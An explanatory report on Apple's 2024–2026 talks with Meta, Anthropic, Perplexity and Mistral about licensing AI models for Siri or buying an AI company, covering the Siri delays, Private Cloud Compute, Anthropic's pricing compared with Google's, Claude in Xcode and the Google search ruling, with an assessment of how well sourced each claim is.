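# Apple's AI partnership and acquisition talks with Meta, Anthropic, Perplexity and Mistral

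## Why was Apple looking for outside AI, and how do we know about the talks?

Siri is the voice assistant that Apple has built into the iPhone since 2011. In 2024 and 2025, news organisations reported that Apple had talked with Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, about using their AI models. They also reported that Apple had considered buying either Perplexity, a start-up that runs an AI search engine, or Mistral, a French start-up that develops AI models. Apple bought neither, and it never released a version of Siri built on a Meta or Anthropic model. The new Siri that Apple released in September 2026 uses models it developed with Google.

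Most of these talks were about large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, is built on such a model. According to Bloomberg's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025), Apple came to the technology about two years after ChatGPT's release.

### Apple Intelligence and the ChatGPT arrangement

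Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its name for the AI features of its operating systems, at its annual developer conference on 10 June 2024. It promised tools that rewrite and summarise text, rank notifications and create images (Apple, 2024).

Two of Apple's own language models did most of this work. One had about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and ran on the phone itself, while a larger one ran on Apple's servers. Apple (2024) reported that human graders preferred the small model to somewhat larger ones from Mistral and Meta, and that the server model compared favourably with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the time of ChatGPT's launch. The evaluation also included GPT-4, but Apple did not list it among the models its own compared well with. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) concluded that the server model was comparable to GPT-3.5. Apple therefore had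 a good small model, but its large one was roughly a generation behind OpenAI's best.

ChatGPT filled some of that gap. Apple let Siri and its writing tools pass requests to the chatbot, which then ran on OpenAI's newer GPT-4o, and people could use it free and without an account. The feature reached users in December 2024, and Axios' *What Apple's AI knows about you* (2024) described it that month as part of the latest update. MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* (2026) reports that OpenAI never had exclusive rights, so Apple was free to add other chatbots.

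The arrangement later soured. Bloomberg's *Apple-OpenAI Alliance Frays, Setting Up Possible Legal Fight* (May 2026) cited unnamed people who said OpenAI had not seen the benefits it expected and was preparing possible legal action. The Next Web's *OpenAI is preparing to sue Apple* reported that OpenAI had thought the deal could bring in billions of dollars a year.

### The Siri that did not arrive

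The most ambitious part of the 2024 announcement was a Siri that could draw on a user's messages, mail and files, understand what was on the screen, and act inside apps. In Apple's example, a user asks "When is Mom's flight landing?" and Siri finds the flight details on the phone and checks them against live flight tracking.

John Gruber, who writes the Apple commentary site Daring Fireball, explains why a question about Mom's flight is hard for Siri to answer in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025). Siri could already identify "Mom". It would also need to search private mail and texts, pick out the current trip rather than one from 2019, and look up that flight's status. It would have to get all of this right every time, because a user who trusted a wrong answer could leave their mother waiting at the airport.

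Apple could not make the new Siri features reliable enough. On 7 March 2025 a spokeswoman told Gruber that they would take "longer than we thought" and that Apple expected to release them "in the coming year". A week later Bloomberg reported that Robby Walker, who then ran Siri, had explained at an internal meeting that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time (quoted in Willison, 2025). Gruber was confident that the features would come with the next yearly round of operating systems, but Apple released the overhauled Siri a year later than that, with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026).

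The delay was embarrassing because Apple had spent months advertising the unfinished features on television to sell the iPhone 16. Fortune (2025) noted that Apple stopped promoting them in early 2025. Apple later settled a class action over its AI advertising for $250 million, according to The Next Web.

Apple changed its AI leadership within two weeks of the announcement. Bloomberg reported on 20 March 2025 that chief executive Tim Cook had lost confidence in AI head John Giannandrea's ability to deliver products (the full report is available as Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Shuffles AI Executive Ranks in Bid to Turn Around Siri*). Cook gave Siri to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset, and put Rockwell under software chief Craig Federighi. Giannandrea kept AI research until December 2025, when Apple (2025) announced that he would step down and retire the following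 spring.

It is hard to tell from outside how much a better model would have helped Siri. A stronger language model should help with judgements such as telling this week's trip from an old one. But connecting Siri safely to dozens of apps is ordinary engineering, and Bloomberg reported that Siri had engineering and quality problems long before Giannandrea took over. *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (Christoffel, 2026) relays Rockwell's account that Apple rebuilt Siri from the ground up. That suggests the model was only part of the problem, and that no outside supplier could have fixed Siri just by providing a better one.

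### Two jobs for an outside model

News reports often described a company's AI as "coming to Siri", which can mean two different things. In a chatbot hand-off, Siri passes a request to another company's chatbot, as it does with ChatGPT. An underlying model runs Siri itself, whether Apple or another company made it.

Under Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, Siri can hand a question to ChatGPT only if the user has switched on the ChatGPT extension. Siri first checks whether the user asked for ChatGPT by name. If not, it judges whether ChatGPT might have something useful to offer and, in the standard setting, asks permission before sending anything. MacRumors says that users have to say or type "ChatGPT" to get its answers. Apple's rules don't require this, though the complaint may well describe how the feature behaves in practice. The question then goes to OpenAI, which runs the model and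 returns an answer for Siri to display. ChatGPT receives only the question and whatever the user chose to attach, so it cannot search the user's email for a flight number and say when the plane lands. A hand-off suits requests that don't depend on personal information, such as those for a recipe or a poem.

OpenAI sees the request in this case, along with any attachments and some details such as time zone, country and device type, but Apple hides the user's internet address. For people without an account, OpenAI is not allowed to train on the request, or to store it unless the law requires it. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations* gives the same account. Once a user signs in, OpenAI's policies apply, and it may keep conversations and train on them, depending on the user's settings.

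Apple considered running Siri on an outside model in mid-2025, when it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to train versions of their models for Apple's own servers, according to the Bloomberg report summarised in Engadget's *Apple may power Siri with Anthropic or OpenAI models amid AI struggles*. If a user asked about a flight, the model would interpret the question, work out which messages to search, pick the right trip, request the flight's status and word the reply. The user would see only Siri and might never learn whose model it used. Apple would have run the model, and the company that made it would have seen neither the question nor the user's email.

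Relying on an outside company for Siri's underlying model also makes Apple more dependent than a hand-off partnership does. If the model supplier leaves, Siri stops working until Apple has a replacement, whereas losing a hand-off partner removes only one optional feature.

### Private Cloud Compute

The servers in that plan belong to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. An AI server has to read a request to answer it. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's engineers accept that this rules out complete end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient can read a message, and describe what they built instead.

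Before sending anything, the phone checks that a server is genuine and runs software listed in a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only a small group of approved servers can read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and the equipment that directs traffic inside the data centre has no key to decrypt the request. The chosen server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Apple also left out the tools administrators normally use to log in to a machine and inspect it, so that its own staff cannot read requests even while repairing a fault. It promised to publish the software of every production version so that outside researchers could check these claims.

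*PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, called the design exceptional but stressed that Apple still needs access to unencrypted data, because methods for computing on encrypted data cannot yet handle work of this size. The system's privacy therefore depends on Apple's hardware and software behaving as described. That is a weaker guarantee than end-to-end encryption, but much stronger than a promise in a privacy policy.

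These terms are demanding for a supplier. A company that licensed its model for this system would have to let a copy run on machines whose software Apple controls, and it would receive no user conversations to learn from. In 2024 and 2025, it would also have had to adapt the model to Apple's own chips. Apple relaxed the chip requirement in June 2026, when it extended the system to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, as described in its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple still approves all the software.

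### Build, buy or license

Apple had three ways to get a better model. It could build one, as it already planned to. It could buy a company that had one, which would also bring the staff and full control. Or it could license one, which means paying to use another company's model. These options can be combined. For example, a company can license a model for two years while it builds its own, or buy a start-up mainly for its engineers.

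Five executives recur in the reports. Cook was chief executive throughout the talks and became executive chairman on 1 September 2026, under a succession plan Apple (2026) announced in April. Federighi runs software engineering and has overseen Siri since the March 2025 change, with Rockwell in direct charge. Eddy Cue heads Apple's services business and was responsible for Siri from 2012 to 2017. Adrian Perica leads corporate development, the group that handles acquisitions.

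### How good the evidence is

Almost everything known about the talks comes from three news organisations, Bloomberg, the Wall Street Journal and The Information, and from people they did not name. The main reports are these:

- June 2024: the Wall Street Journal, on talks with Meta, Anthropic and Perplexity
- June 2025: Bloomberg, on a possible purchase of Perplexity
- June 2025: Bloomberg, on Anthropic or OpenAI as the supplier of Siri's underlying model
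- July 2025: Bloomberg, on Mistral as a possible purchase
- August 2025: Bloomberg, on talks with Google
- August 2025: The Information, on internal discussions about buying Mistral or Perplexity

Hundreds of articles repeated these stories, so there is less independent evidence than the number of articles suggests. Bloomberg's *Apple, Meta Have Held Talks for an AI Partnership, WSJ Reports* (2024), for example, repeats the Journal's account and adds only that Meta declined to comment and Apple did not reply, so the two articles count as one source.

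The claims come in three grades. Some are on the record, meaning that Apple or a named person made them publicly. These include the statement of 7 March 2025 about the delay and everything in Apple's technical papers. A company's public statements can still be wrong or selective, but it is accountable for them.

Later events confirmed other claims that first came from unnamed people. Apple's spokeswoman declined to comment on Rockwell's appointment in March 2025, but by June 2026 he was speaking to journalists as the head of Siri. Bloomberg's report that Apple might use another company's technology to power Siri was also broadly right, since Apple announced in June 2026 that it had built its new models in collaboration with Google. This record is a reason to take the same reporters' other claims seriously, but it does not confirm every detail of their stories. Rockwell did take over Siri,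 but the claim that Cook had "lost confidence" in Giannandrea still rests on unnamed people, and Cook publicly thanked Giannandrea in December 2025.

The remaining claims, including most of the reporting on possible acquisitions, come from anonymous sources and are unconfirmed. Readers can check early reports of a completed deal against the announcement and the new product, but an idea that executives discuss and drop usually leaves nothing to check. The lack of confirmation therefore counts only slightly against these stories. However, their details, such as who favoured a purchase and how far the discussions went, depend on the memory and motives of unnamed people.

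## Why did the talks with Meta and Anthropic not lead to a new Siri?

Apple appears to have turned Meta down after brief talks in March 2024. It went much further with Anthropic, testing Claude as Siri's underlying model in 2025 and preferring it to the alternatives, but the two companies could not agree on a price. Apple did add Claude to Xcode, its program for developing software for Apple devices, and Apple's own staff reportedly use Claude widely.

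### Two accounts of the Meta talks

The Wall Street Journal reported on 23 June 2024 that Meta had discussed building its AI model into Apple Intelligence, and that Anthropic and Perplexity were also talking to Apple. According to the Reuters summary in the Cyprus Mail, the discussions could still fall through. AI companies would have sold premium subscriptions through Apple Intelligence, so Apple was mainly offering access to its customers. AppleInsider described a similar arrangement for ChatGPT, in which neither side paid the other, but OpenAI could gain subscribers and Apple would collect its App Store commission.

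Bloomberg contradicted part of this a day later. It reported, in the story that opens The Star's *Apple spurned idea of iPhone AI partnership with Meta months ago*, that the two companies' talks, held in March, were brief and never reached a formal stage. Apple had no active plans to use Llama, Meta's family of language models. Meta approached Apple first, according to heise online's *Apple is also said to have been interested in Meta's AI*.

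Both accounts say that Apple and Meta discussed using Meta's AI on the iPhone, and neither reports that they signed anything. They differ on whether the talks were still going on in June. MacRumors' *Apple Wasn't Interested in AI Partnership With Meta Due to Privacy Concerns* (2024) took the Journal to mean that they were. But Reuters' summary says only that Meta had "discussed" the idea, which would also be true if the talks had ended in March. The Journal may have been right that the companies had talked but out of date on whether they still were.

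### Was privacy the reason?

Bloomberg's sources said Apple turned Meta down partly because it did not think Meta's privacy practices were strict enough. The two companies had been fighting over privacy for years. Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before they track people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, used this kind of tracking to target adverts and check whether they led to purchases. Meta claimed the change reduced its 2022 revenue by $10 billion, according to Quartz. Apple had also criticised Meta so often that Bloomberg called the idea of putting Llama on the iPhone a "stark about-face", as quoted in Slashdot's *Apple Spurned Idea of iPhone AI Partnership With Meta Months Ago*.

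This history makes the privacy explanation believable, but it also gives Apple other motives. Even without any particular worry about data, Apple might have refused because a deal would look bad or because it did not want to help an old opponent. The explanation also flattered Apple, and it came from unnamed people two weeks after the company launched Apple Intelligence with privacy as a selling point.

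How convincing the explanation is depends on what Meta's model would have done. Apple's objection makes good sense if Siri would have passed people's questions to a Meta chatbot. AppleInsider guessed that Meta would never have agreed to the limits on using those questions that OpenAI had accepted.

The privacy explanation makes less sense if Apple had wanted to run the model itself. Llama was an open-weight model, so Meta published its trained parameters for others to run on their own machines. If Apple had put Llama on its own servers, Meta would not have seen users' questions, and its handling of user data would hardly have mattered. Apple would still have needed Meta's permission, because the Llama 3 licence required it for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

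The proposal was probably for a hand-off. Bloomberg described it as a plan to integrate Meta's "AI chatbot", and the subscriptions in the Journal's report also suggest this. So the privacy objection probably applied to the deal the companies discussed.

Besides its concerns about privacy, Apple thought OpenAI's product was better, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by both AppleInsider and afaqs!'s *Apple rejects Meta's partnership for AI on iPhone*. Efrati, a journalist at The Information, gave this some support when he reported that Federighi had said Apple was starting with OpenAI because it was "the best". Once Apple had ChatGPT, a second and weaker chatbot from Meta would have added little, and Apple would have had to explain to its customers why it now trusted Meta, so even a modest worry about privacy could have been enough to end the talks.

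### Claude as the model behind Siri

Anthropic had been talking to Apple since at least March 2024. Fortune (2024) carried a Bloomberg story that named it among the companies Apple had consulted about a chatbot feature, and Efrati wrote in June that a colleague at The Information had also heard of the talks. The Journal reported them too, so this claim has better support than most in this episode. But the early talks may not have been serious. According to a May 2025 Bloomberg story, published in full as Deccan Chronicle's *Apple, Anthropic Team Up To Build AI Coding Platform*, Apple seriously considered only Google and OpenAI in 2024.

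Anthropic's chances improved after Rockwell and Federighi took over Siri in March 2025. On 30 June, Bloomberg Law's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (2025) reported that Apple might replace its own models with Anthropic's or OpenAI's and had asked both companies for versions to test.

Rockwell and Federighi had started the comparison, according to passages from the same report in iDownloadBlog's *OpenAI or Anthropic could rescue Siri, proving Apple’s incompetence in AI*. Apple tested Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Apple weighs abandoning its own AI for Siri*. heise online's *Siri U-turn* adds that the tests covered whether each model could run on Private Cloud Compute. After several rounds, Rockwell and other executives concluded that Anthropic's technology was the most promising for Siri, and Perica, the head of corporate development,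 opened talks with the company.

Apple has not published its test questions or scores, so it is hard to know how large Claude's lead was. Gruber (2025) doubted that it was large. He had tried the Claude and Gemini apps and used ChatGPT every day, and he thought the three were close, with Siri at least two generations behind. Using a consumer app does not test whether a model can pick the right email or operate another app correctly, so Apple's engineers may have seen differences that he could not. Still, if he was roughly right, any of the three would have been a huge improvement on what Apple had, and Apple had little reason to pay a large premium for the best one.

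Apple was also under less time pressure than the headlines suggested. MacRumors' *Apple Could Use ChatGPT or Claude to Power Siri* (2025) distinguished the personal features that Apple had delayed in March from "LLM Siri", a later rebuild of the assistant around a large language model. The outside model was meant for the rebuild, which MacRumors expected in autumn 2026. Apple was still developing an in-house version of LLM Siri, so it could let a negotiation fail.

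The talks alone caused problems inside Apple. 9to5Mac's *Apple might ditch internal AI efforts for Siri revamp* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that some members of Apple's model team felt executives were blaming them for the company's slow progress. Competitors were offering pay packages of up to $40 million a year. Tom Gunter, one of Apple's most senior language-model researchers, left that month, and the engineers behind MLX, Apple's open-source machine-learning software, threatened to leave until Apple made them counteroffers. Rival pay explains some of this, but a plan to replace the team's work can't have helped, and Apple would need the same people if it ever wanted to stop licensing other companies' models.

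### What Anthropic's price would have meant

Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that Anthropic was asking for a multibillion-dollar annual fee that would rise sharply each year. A later Bloomberg story, summarised in Search Engine Journal's *Apple To Lean On Google Gemini For Siri Overhaul*, put the cost of Claude at more than $1.5 billion a year.

Mark Gurman, Bloomberg's main Apple reporter, gave a fuller account on the podcast TBPN in January 2026. MacRumors' *New Siri* quotes him as saying that Apple had been "going to rebuild Siri around Claude", but that Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, with the price doubling annually for the next three years.

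None of these reports gives an exact starting fee. The table below uses an assumed fee of $2 billion for the first year and also shows the result for $1.5 billion. For Google, it uses the price of roughly $1 billion a year from Bloomberg Government's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025), on the assumption that it stays flat.

| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
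|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, assuming $2 billion at first | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Anthropic, starting from $1.5 billion | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 10.5 |
| Google, at the reported price | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

On the first assumption, Claude would have cost between four and five times as much as Gemini. The doubling matters more than the starting fee because a fee that doubles each year adds up to seven times the first year's payment over three years. Anthropic would have had to start at about $430 million to match Google's total over that period.

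Apple could have afforded $14 billion, since Google alone reportedly paid it about $20 billion a year to be the default search engine. The structure of the deal was probably a bigger problem. According to Bloomberg, Apple wanted to use an outside model only until its own were good enough. Under Anthropic's terms, the price would have been highest in the final year, just when Apple hoped to be leaving. If Apple's own models were late again, it would have had to negotiate an extension with a supplier that Siri could not run without.

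Anthropic had reasons to ask for a high fee. In a hand-off, an AI company gets its name in front of iPhone users and a chance to sell them subscriptions, which is why OpenAI was willing to supply ChatGPT without a fee. A company whose model runs invisibly inside Siri gets neither, and on Apple's servers it would not get any user data either, so the fee would have been almost all Anthropic gained. This is an inference from the two kinds of deal. Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters asked about the talks in June 2025 (Babu, *Apple weighs using Anthropic or OpenAI to power Siri in major reversal*).

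The account of the price comes essentially from one reporter, Gurman. His reports from June 2025 and January 2026 agree on a multibillion-dollar fee that rose steeply, but they come from the same newsroom and perhaps the same sources, who may have wanted to present Apple as a tough negotiator. The Google side of the comparison has a little more support. 9to5Mac's *Apple will pay billions for Gemini; OpenAI decided against Siri deal* cites a Financial Times source who expected Apple to pay Google several billion dollars over time, which is compatible with $1 billion a year.

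Apple publicly gave a different reason for choosing Google. In a joint statement announcing their partnership in January 2026, quoted in PYMNTS's *Apple Considered Anthropic and OpenAI Before Partnering With Google on AI*, the companies said that Google's technology provided "the most capable foundation" for Apple's models. Companies rarely announce that they chose the cheaper supplier, so this is weak evidence against the explanation that Apple chose Google for its price. Apple's stated reason could still be partly true, since Gemini may have improved after the tests that Claude won.

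Cult of Mac's *Apple almost rebuilt Siri around Claude* attributes Google's comeback to Gemini 3, which came out in November 2025, but the dates don't fit well, because Bloomberg reported on 5 November, before that release, that Apple and Google were already finalising their agreement. TidBITS's *Apple Turns to Google's Gemini to Power Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2026) suggests Apple chose Google because it was profitable and had worked with Apple for years, while Anthropic and OpenAI were still burning investors' money. That may well have mattered to Apple, but it was just as true in June 2025, when Apple was pursuing Anthropic anyway, so price remains the best explanation.

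Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that Apple was considering OpenAI as an alternative because of the dispute with Anthropic. But a person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that in autumn 2025 the company had made "a conscious decision" not to become Apple's custom model provider and to concentrate on building its own AI device. 9to5Mac points out that this does not show that Apple ever offered OpenAI a contract, so OpenAI may only have decided that it would decline one if asked.

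### Claude in Xcode

While the Siri talks were failing, Apple and Anthropic were working together on a different product. In June 2024, Apple had announced Swift Assist, its own AI coding tool for Xcode, but never released it. Apple's engineers had complained that the company's system made things up and could slow them down, according to the Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. By May 2025, Apple was giving its engineers a new version of Xcode that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. They could ask it in a chat window to write or change code, and it could test an app's interface and help find bugs. Apple had not yet decided whether to release it.

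Outside developers got a version within a few months. MacRumors' *Apple Releases Xcode 26 Beta 7 With GPT-5 Support and Claude Integration* (2025) reported that Claude first appeared in a test release of Xcode 26 on 28 August 2025. The finished program followed on 15 September. According to Anthropic, developers could ask Claude questions about their code, have it fix or extend the code, and generate documentation. They had to log in with their own Claude account, on a paid plan that included Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

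This first version handled one request at a time. Apple's *Xcode 26.3 unlocks the power of agentic coding* (2026), published on 3 February, announced coding agents, which are programs that carry out longer tasks by themselves. A developer can give Anthropic's Claude Agent or OpenAI's Codex a goal, and the agent works out which files to change, edits them, builds the app and tries again if something fails. Anthropic says Claude can also capture an image of the interface it is building and correct any mistakes it finds. Apple released the finished version later that month, and in June it announced Xcode 27, which added an agent from Google, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Just Unveiled Xcode 27 With ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Built In* (2026).

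Apple also seems to rely on Claude for its own work. Gurman said in January 2026 that the company "runs on Anthropic", which supplied much of the AI behind its product development and internal tools, and that Apple had custom versions of Claude on its own servers. In spring 2026, Apple accidentally included Claude instruction files, which tell Claude how a project is organised, in an update to its Apple Support app. BeInCrypto's *Apple Is Using Claude Inside the Company Workflow, Leaked Documents Show* found that one of them referred to an entry in Apple's internal bug tracker, which suggests the project was in active use. The files are good independent evidence that one Apple team used Claude, but they don't show how many others did.

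If Gurman is right about the custom versions, Anthropic was willing to let copies of Claude run on Apple's machines, so Apple's insistence on hosting the model was probably not what blocked the Siri deal. But serving every Siri user is a much larger commitment than serving Apple's own engineers, and Anthropic may have wanted different terms for Siri.

### Why a coding tool was easier to agree on

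The Xcode arrangement avoided the argument over money. Developers pay Anthropic through their own subscriptions, so Apple and Anthropic did not need to agree on what hundreds of millions of Siri users were worth. Unlike a Siri deal, the arrangement also gives Anthropic customers who know they are using Claude and can upgrade to a more expensive plan.

Apple took on much less risk too. Xcode 26 accepted both ChatGPT and Claude accounts, and developers could connect other companies' models or run one on their own Mac, according to Apple's release text, quoted in *Xcode 26* (2025). If Anthropic had raised its prices or withdrawn, developers could have switched and Xcode would have kept working. Apple may want the same freedom for Siri. AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) describes code in iOS 27 for swapping the model, though Nicolas (2026), in *Siri-Unterbau*,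 notes that Apple has not opened it to the public.

Privacy is also simpler, because a developer who connects Claude chooses to send it code under Anthropic's terms, whereas Siri would be reading private messages for people who may never have heard of Anthropic. Mistakes also do less harm, because programmers expect to check code and can run it, see it fail and undo the change before it affects any customer. Someone who asks Siri when a flight lands usually has no similar way to check the answer.

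## Why did Apple consider buying Perplexity or Mistral, and why did it not?

Apple seems to have considered Perplexity mainly as insurance against losing Google's search payments, and Mistral for its models and engineers. No one has publicly reported that Apple offered to buy either company. A court ruling in September 2025 removed much of the reason for buying Perplexity, and Apple's leaders were already reluctant to spend billions on a start-up.

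### What each company would have added

Perplexity's product in 2025 was a search engine that used a language model to write answers from current web pages and showed its sources, according to MacRumors' *Apple Discussed Buying Mistral AI and Perplexity* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Apple has held internal discussions about acquiring Perplexity* (2025) reported that Perplexity received 780 million requests in May 2025 and that its traffic was growing by 20% a month.

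Perplexity's models came largely from other companies, and its subscribers got access to models from suppliers such as OpenAI. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, in *Perplexity AI估值超300亿美元，英伟达拟参与新一轮融资* (2026), Perplexity trains no foundation models (large general-purpose models) of its own and sends each task to whichever supplier's model suits it.

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, specialised in making open-weight models that were smaller, faster and easier to run than many competitors'.

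Perplexity could have given Apple a search engine and a known AI brand, but not an underlying model for Siri. Mistral could have supplied that model and the people to improve it, but Apple would still have needed another company's search engine for Siri to answer questions about today's news.

Mistral was also a less obvious fit because Apple was already best at small, efficient models. In Apple's 2024 tests, graders preferred its phone model to a Mistral model more than twice the size. Mistral also published the weights of many of its models, so Apple could have run those without buying the company, provided the licences allowed it. Buying Mistral would mainly have given Apple engineers and control over future models.

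### The Perplexity discussions

Bloomberg reported on 20 June 2025 that Perica, Apple's head of acquisitions, had discussed a possible bid for Perplexity with Cue and the company's top AI decision-makers. *Apple executives have held internal talks about buying AI startup Perplexity* (Gurman, 2025) described the discussions as early and said Apple had not raised a bid with Perplexity's management. But the two companies had met several times in the preceding months, and Apple's AI team was evaluating Perplexity's technology.

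Apple was also considering a partnership that would have made Perplexity a search option in Safari and built it into Siri. The Wall Street Journal had named Perplexity as a possible partner a year earlier. Apple also had an in-house alternative. Walker, the former head of Siri, was leading a project called Knowledge to build a ChatGPT rival that could use information from the open web.

Cue had confirmed some of this under oath in May 2025, when he testified in the Google antitrust case. He said "We've been pretty impressed with what Perplexity has done" and that Apple had started discussions with the company about its work. In response to Bloomberg's story, Perplexity said it had "no knowledge of any current or future M&A discussions" (mergers and acquisitions) involving itself. It gave Reuters a similar answer in August, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Apple internally discussed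 buying Mistral, Perplexity, the Information reports*.

These statements are compatible because Cue was talking about meetings on Perplexity's technology, while Bloomberg described a bid that executives had debated only among themselves. Perplexity could have attended the meetings and truthfully said it knew nothing of a bid. Its June statement also covered only "current or future" talks, which left out Meta's failed attempt to buy the company earlier that year.

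The meetings are well established, but the reports that Apple considered a bid rely on unnamed sources. The commentator M.G. Siegler, in *Apple Ponders Perplexity*, found the leak strange because news of possible deals usually comes from lawyers or investors, whereas this was a private conversation among a few of Apple's most senior people. It is not publicly known who leaked the conversation or why.

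### Why the Google case mattered

In August 2024, US District Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in online search. By May 2025 he was deciding on remedies, which could include banning Google's payments to be the default search engine. Those payments were worth roughly $20 billion a year to Apple.

Those payments gave Apple a strong reason not to run a search engine. Google was paying it for doing almost nothing, and Apple would lose that money if it sent Safari users to its own service. Mehta's court found that the prospect of this loss discouraged Apple from launching a search engine, PPC Land reported. A ban on the payments would have removed that reason and left Apple looking for another way to earn money from searches, which would have made Perplexity much more valuable to it. Gurman wrote that Apple probably wouldn't approach Perplexity until the court had ruled.

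AI threatened the payments even without a ban. Cue testified that Safari searches fell in April 2025 for the first time in 22 years, and Fortune (2025) quoted him blaming ChatGPT and Perplexity. Google replied that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Back On 'AI Hurting Search' Testimony*. Both claims could be true, since iPhone owners can search in Google's app instead of Safari. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) pointed out that Cue had a motive to describe the search market as already competitive, because Apple wanted to keep its $20 billion.

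Some of Cue's testimony counts against the idea that Apple wanted a search engine. Courthouse News' *Apple exec testifies AI may replace iPhones in 10 years* (2025) reported him saying that AI search tools were "just not good enough" yet to add to Safari. He also said Apple probably would not enter the search market even without Google's money, because it was happy to rely on partners. But this testimony also served Apple's interest in keeping Google's payments. If Apple would never compete with Google anyway, the payments do less harm to competition, and the court has less reason to ban them.

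Mehta announced his decision on 2 September 2025. Google could keep paying Apple to be the default search engine but could no longer demand exclusivity (Bloomberg, *Apple Gains on US Ruling That Spares Search Deal With Google*, 2025). The ban on exclusivity also covers Google's Gemini AI products (Kahn and Oreskovic, *Judge rules Google must share some search data*, 2025). 9to5Mac reported that Apple could promote other search engines, change its default every year and offer competing AI products while Google remained the default in Safari. A commentary in Tech Policy Press criticised the ruling for leaving in place the payments at the centre of the case.

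The ruling weakened the case for buying Perplexity. Apple kept its $20 billion in income from Google, which gave it a reason not to compete with Google. It was also free to add Perplexity to Safari or Siri without owning it. Apple still had to worry about people leaving Safari for chatbots in the longer term, but it no longer needed to replace the Google income. It is uncertain whether the ruling ended the discussions, because Apple had shown little interest in a large deal even before it.

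### Mistral and the disagreement between Cue and Federighi

Bloomberg reported on 13 July 2025 that Apple was seriously considering buying Mistral, according to *Apple Eyeing Potential Acquisition of Mistral AI, Report Suggests* (Singh, 2025). The Information published a fuller account on 26 August, *Apple’s Aversion to Big Deals Could Thwart Its AI Push*, by Tilley, Ma and Pau. Investment bankers had proposed a major AI acquisition or another kind of deal to Apple that summer. Apple's response was lukewarm, according to *Apple Reportedly Discusses Acquiring Mistral And Perplexity* (Gill, 2025). It told the bankers that it was continuing with smaller AI deals, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple still debating Mistral and Perplexity M&A amid looming Google Search shakeup*.

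Cue was the strongest supporter of a large purchase. He had previously argued for buying Netflix and Tesla, and Cook had turned down both, so his support was weak evidence that a deal was coming. Federighi was reluctant because he believed his own engineers could build what Apple needed.

Federighi seems to have been open to using other companies' technology, since he and Rockwell had started the tests of outside models for Siri a few months earlier. A licence can be temporary, whereas buying Mistral would have given Apple a second model team alongside its own. Federighi could consistently favour licensing for a while and building for the long term, though he has not publicly explained his view in these terms.

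The evidence on Mistral is thinner than on Perplexity. According to Sriram's *Apple internally discussed buying Mistral, Perplexity, the Information reports*, the description of Cue's position comes from one person "familiar with his thinking", and Reuters could not verify the story. None of these reports describes a meeting between Apple and Mistral or a test of Mistral's models for Siri.

### What Cook said about acquisitions

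Press accounts made Cook sound keener on a big purchase than he was. Sriram wrote that Cook had signalled openness to larger AI acquisitions, a shift from Apple's usual caution. Techzine's *Apple considered acquiring Mistral AI and Perplexity* went further and claimed he had said Apple could catch up by buying a larger AI company.

On Apple's July 2025 earnings call, an analyst asked whether the company needed to speed up its AI plans, given that it had rarely made big acquisitions (transcript in Snell, 2025, *This is Tim*). Cook replied that Apple had bought about seven companies so far that year, all small and not all in AI. He said Apple was "very open to M&A that accelerates our roadmap" and "not stuck on a certain size company", but he had nothing to announce.

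Cook therefore left open the possibility of a large deal without saying that he wanted one. His answer fits what Apple was reportedly telling bankers, so he need not have changed his mind during August. On the same call, he declined to speculate about what Apple would do if the Google payments stopped.

### Price and other obstacles

Perplexity's latest funding round had valued it at $14 billion. Apple's largest purchase had been the headphone maker Beats, for $3 billion in 2014, so Perplexity would have cost nearly five times as much even without the premium owners usually expect. Apple had also spent $1 billion on Intel's modem business and about as much on a stake in the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, but it seldom spent more than $100 million on a company, according to MacRumors. Mistral was in talks to raise $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, more than three times the price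 of Beats.

Apple could easily have afforded either company. Perplexity's $14 billion valuation equalled about eight months of default-search payments, and Apple spent $21 billion buying back shares in the June quarter of 2025 alone. It was less clear that either was worth the price. For $14 billion, Apple could pay for about 14 years of Gemini at the roughly $1 billion a year that Bloomberg later reported.

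Meta's experience also suggests that Perplexity was expensive. Meta had dropped its own attempt to buy the company over financial terms, according to SiliconANGLE. It was willing to spend heavily at the time, and then paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data.

Perplexity relied on other companies' models, which was a serious problem if Apple wanted to fix Siri. Apple would have had to keep paying those companies or switch Perplexity to Apple's own models, which were already the weak point. Siegler also thought OpenAI might become less cooperative if Apple bought Perplexity. The reliance mattered less if Apple wanted a search engine, because Perplexity already used several suppliers and could replace one with another.

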